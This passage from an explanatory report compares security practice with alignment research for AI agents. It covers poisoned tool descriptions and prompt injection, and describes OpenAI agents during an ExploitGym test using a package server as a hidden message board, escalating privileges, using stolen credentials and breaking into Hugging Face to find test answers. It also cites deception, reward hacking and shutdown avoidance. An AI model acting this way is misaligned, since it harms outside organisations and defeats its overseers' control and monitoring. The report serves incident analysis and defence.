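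These checks work much less well when the attack is in a tool's description. Malicious code has to do something, such as open a file or contact a website, and a scanner can look for that. A poisoned description does nothing until a model reads it, and it may look like a normal one. Li and Gao found an innocent email server whose description told the model to use a second tool to remove messages from the inbox. An attacker who wanted to hide messages from the user could write almost the same sentence. A reviewer has to know what the developer intended and what the user wants to tell the two apart, and signatures and hashes don't record either.

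Some of the text that reaches the model doesn't come from the server's developer. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file into the model's context. A registry can verify that the connector is GitHub's own, and a lock file can keep its code from changing, but neither controls the files the connector reads, which strangers can write.

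## How security practice entered agent safety, and what it misses

Lock files, provenance records and scanners all guard against tampering with what an agent uses. Security engineers have worked on that problem for decades, and much of the advice for agent developers comes from them. Alignment researchers study a different problem, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend, without an attacker causing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems although nobody had told them to, so the case is a good test of what security advice covers.

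### From AutoGPT to safety reports

AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, was one of the first agents that many people tried. It could browse the web, write files and run code to pursue a goal the user typed in. It asked for approval before each step, but users could turn that off. Security researchers soon showed that text on a web page could make it run an attacker's code. Sotiropoulos and colleagues still use AutoGPT as their example of unexpected code execution in OWASP's Top 10 for agents.

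OWASP's first list of security risks for language models, published in August 2023, included excessive agency, an idea drawn mostly from the much older principle of least privilege. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, published tests of "agent hijacking", its name for indirect prompt injection against agents. The strongest existing attack succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while the strongest one developed for the tests succeeded 81% of the time. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing prompt injection test results in the safety reports for their new models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

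Some of the influence is documented. OWASP refers readers to NIST's post for more on agent hijacking, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the internet company GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production. Other cases show only a resemblance. An injection test in a safety report closely resembles a penetration test, in which a company pays people to break into its systems, but a company could arrive at such a test just by asking whether its product works. OWASP's leaders also did not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies that use their agent guidance.

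A rival explanation is that real incidents led everyone to the same answers, but some of those cases can't be separated from the security tradition. OWASP's leaders say they wrote the Top 10 for agents in response to incidents, and their announcement names an example for six of the ten entries. Several of the six, including the GitHub leak, were demonstrations by security researchers, who were trained to look for confused deputies and found them.

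The timing also doesn't fit very well, because OWASP named excessive agency when few people used agents for anything important. Incidents probably prompt companies to act, and the measures they then take come from the security tradition. Least privilege, isolation and strong authentication were already established when the July break-in led OpenAI to tighten them, and OpenAI wrote afterward that they were as vital as ever.

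### Threats with no attacker

A threat model usually starts with an attacker who wants something, such as credentials. Alignment researchers more often start with training. Developers reward a model for scoring well, and the model may learn to do so in a way they never wanted, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A filter for planted instructions would not have caught this behavior, because the agent learned it in training.

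OWASP's longer list covers this kind of failure under threat T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviors. OWASP writes in one description that agents develop such strategies "without direct malicious input", which is close to what alignment researchers mean. A few pages later, it attributes the same threat to attackers exploiting prompt injection or a model's tendency to bypass constraints.

The five scenarios fit the first description better, because none includes an attacker. In one, a trading agent puts its profit targets ahead of regulations. In another, an agent manipulates its availability targets to avoid being shut down. A third comes from a 2023 test of GPT-4 by the research group now called METR, in which the model told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The scenarios are not equally strong evidence. The story of a military drone that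 treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle was a thought experiment, according to the US Air Force officer who had told it.

For T7, OWASP recommends several of the same controls it recommends against attackers: policy restrictions, human confirmation of risky actions, and logging and monitoring. These work well in both cases. For example, the invoice agent's list of approved bank accounts would block a wrong payment whether a fraudster or the agent itself had chosen the account.

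The controls aimed at the model are much vaguer. OWASP wants developers to train models to refuse harmful tasks, but in the trading scenario the task is harmless and only the method is wrong. OWASP also suggests "truthfulness verification models" and checks on whether an agent behaves consistently, without explaining how to build either. It acknowledges that this threat is at an early stage and points to research by Anthropic and OpenAI.

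The term "rogue agents" has shifted in a similar way, and now covers both agents that an attacker has taken over and agents that have gone wrong on their own. In the longer list, a rogue agent is a malicious or compromised agent that may spread hidden malicious logic to others. In the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate ASI10, the entry on rogue agents, with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is the Replit agent that deleted a database.

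For the rogue agents on its longer list, OWASP recommends limits on autonomy, controlled hosting, monitoring and regular testing by people who try to break the system. These measures could contain an agent whether its behavior came from an attacker's text or from training, but they wouldn't necessarily show a company which was the cause. The company needs to know because removing the attacker's text won't fix behavior the model learned in training.

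### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off, in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI gave the agents access to Artifactory, a package server on its own network, so they could install software.

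The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for Artifactory, so they didn't have to break in. By May 26, agents had found a way to make the server send requests to the internet for them. A month later, they exploited a flaw in the server to become administrators.

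OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the message board and some of the internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, before the leaders handling the incident understood what the message board meant.

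The next day, agents rebuilt the board by writing messages in the names of folders. They got back onto the internet through other weaknesses in Artifactory. On July 10, one agent found and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset. By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert on July 19, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day.

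The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the break-in were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. Some had read the published version of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so breaking into Hugging Face could not improve their scores.

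Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who co-wrote the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorized, but carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't include harming real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. That message worked much like prompt injection, but no human attacker had written it.

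### Which controls would have helped

The table lists ordinary controls that were missing or too weak.

| Control | What the agents did without it | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for each run | Used a shared login to exchange notes | Made the first board harder to use; in July, agents created folders without logging in |
| Read-only access to packages | Wrote notes in files, then in folder names | Removed both boards, unless agents also broke the server's permissions |
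| A strict list of permitted internet addresses | Made Artifactory contact outside websites | Closed or narrowed the main way out |
| A rule that an alert stops the run | Continued for a week after the June alert | Ended that run before the outage |
| Shared warnings between teams | Rebuilt a channel that one team had noticed in May | Told the July responders what to look for |
| Faster detection | Worked inside Hugging Face for days | Cut the break-in short |

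None of these controls depends on why the agents acted, so they would also have obstructed a human intruder or an agent following planted instructions. But they might not have been enough, because the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent controls for each security objective, assuming that models will defeat some of them.

A stronger sandbox would have kept the agents in, but the model would still have learned to probe systems outside its task. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that such probing had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Training had rewarded some of these attempts. One agent, told to recreate a hidden software library, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

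OpenAI plans a different kind of remedy for this, with changes to training and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. It also argues that models are safer in its products than in its tests, because the standard ChatGPT software and instructions can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from a test OpenAI designed after the event.

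Outside reviewers examined less of what happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the training runs and the June 27 decision.

OpenAI calls the break-in an outlier, and such events seem to be rare, but laboratories run many evaluations. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, summarizing an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. The co-founder of Mitiga, another security company, writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four laboratories disclosed about 30 cases between July and October, and puts the real number at over 80.

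One of Anthropic's cases shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent is misaligned. A Claude Mythos 5 agent was following setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, so it published a malicious package to PyPI. According to SC Media, the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for its incidents. TechRadar's contributor explains that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the machines connected to the internet. An agent that attacks what it believes is a simulation may not be misaligned, but blocking internet access would have protected the 15 systems either way.

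### What the October guidance excludes

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action.

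The definition excludes prompt injection. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action as instructed if it was caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor deliberately planted in the model. Unlike OWASP, which put attackers and misalignment into one threat, the agencies separated them.

The two are separated because a computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident. NIST plans to cover ordinary cybersecurity incidents elsewhere. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had already proposed separate categories for attacks on AI and for misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its updated guidance the same way, and notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm.

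The exclusion also affects the definition much more than the advice. The agencies recommend least privilege, single-use machines, and a strict list of network addresses behind a monitored gateway, all of which also help against prompt injection. The agencies also want operators to expect agents to often find and exploit setup mistakes.

Other practices would make little sense against a human intruder. Operators should keep copies of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and records of actions the software refused. They should assume that a model's output might contain an attack on the program monitoring it. After an incident in training, they should recover without reinforcing the behavior or making it harder to detect. If a developer just penalizes whatever a monitor catches, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop the behavior, a risk that an incident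 responder who knew only conventional security would probably overlook.

The drawback is that responders have to act before they know the cause. Lebanon24's summary objects that an agent's intent is usually unknown when an incident happens, while investigators do have its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. Hugging Face was in this position in July. It knew that someone had taken its credentials, and it disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in. The "GO" message raises another problem, because the definition doesn't make clear whether an agent that pushes another into an attack is an adversarial source.

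Mitiga's co-founder objects that the guidance is written for laboratories, although none of the organizations harmed in these cases was training or testing an agent at the time. The recommended monitoring also leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but the complaint about victims is fair. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, and companies commonly delete logs after 90 days.

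How an incident is classified can also determine who hears about it. *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor's comment in Global Security Mag, discusses OpenAI agents that had set up an unapproved communication channel. OpenAI at first classified this as misalignment rather than a security incident, so it became public only when researchers published their findings. The vendor adds that alignment tests show how a model is supposed to behave but not what it can access.

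### The model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed safeguards that don't depend on knowing why a model misbehaves. In an essay on October 10, 2026, he argued that companies should treat powerful models as insider risks, much as they treat an employee with access to important systems. According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, he reasoned that any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or be compromised, without necessarily being malicious, so companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that he also wants an authorized person to always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

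Exame's *CEO da Microsoft pede 'freio de emergência' para IA avançada* (2026) reports that Microsoft CEO Nadella cited decades of security practice in establishing identity, limiting privileges and logging activity, and explicitly traced the rule that controls belong outside the model to information security in the 1970s.

The comparison works well for permissions. A bank can require a second signature on large payments without knowing whether a clerk is dishonest, careless or under threat. The comparison works less well for the second signature, because two agents, unlike two clerks, may be copies of one model with the same weaknesses. OpenAI's agents also cooperated when they were supposed to work separately. Nadella's principles, listed in NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026), include using a different model or an independent mechanism to check important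 actions. That should help, although GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face led by a different, unreleased model.

Employers also rely on things that have no clear equivalent for a model, such as references, a salary and the threat of prosecution. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September, is meant to fill part of this gap. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

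OpenAI's agents did the opposite when they faced tasks they couldn't solve. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a model can recognize a rule without following it. The agents that carried out the attack, for example, called it arguably unauthorized.

### What containment leaves open

Containment limits what an agent can reach, but companies also depend on what it produces. Suppose an agent is allowed to edit only the code in one folder, and that code will later run a company's payments. A misaligned agent could write a subtle flaw into it without breaking any restriction. Code review or testing may catch the flaw, but even a perfectly working sandbox would not prevent it. For work like this, somebody has to find out whether the model is trying to do what its users want.

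Outside reviewers have begun to check the companies' answers, another practice familiar to security engineers. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

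METR's October 20 review examines Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

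That supports the people who say containment is not enough. If a model is safe mostly because it can't yet do catastrophic harm, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. But the review doesn't support relying on alignment training instead, since METR didn't credit that with much of the safety either. It also doesn't suggest that companies have already done the ordinary security work. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.
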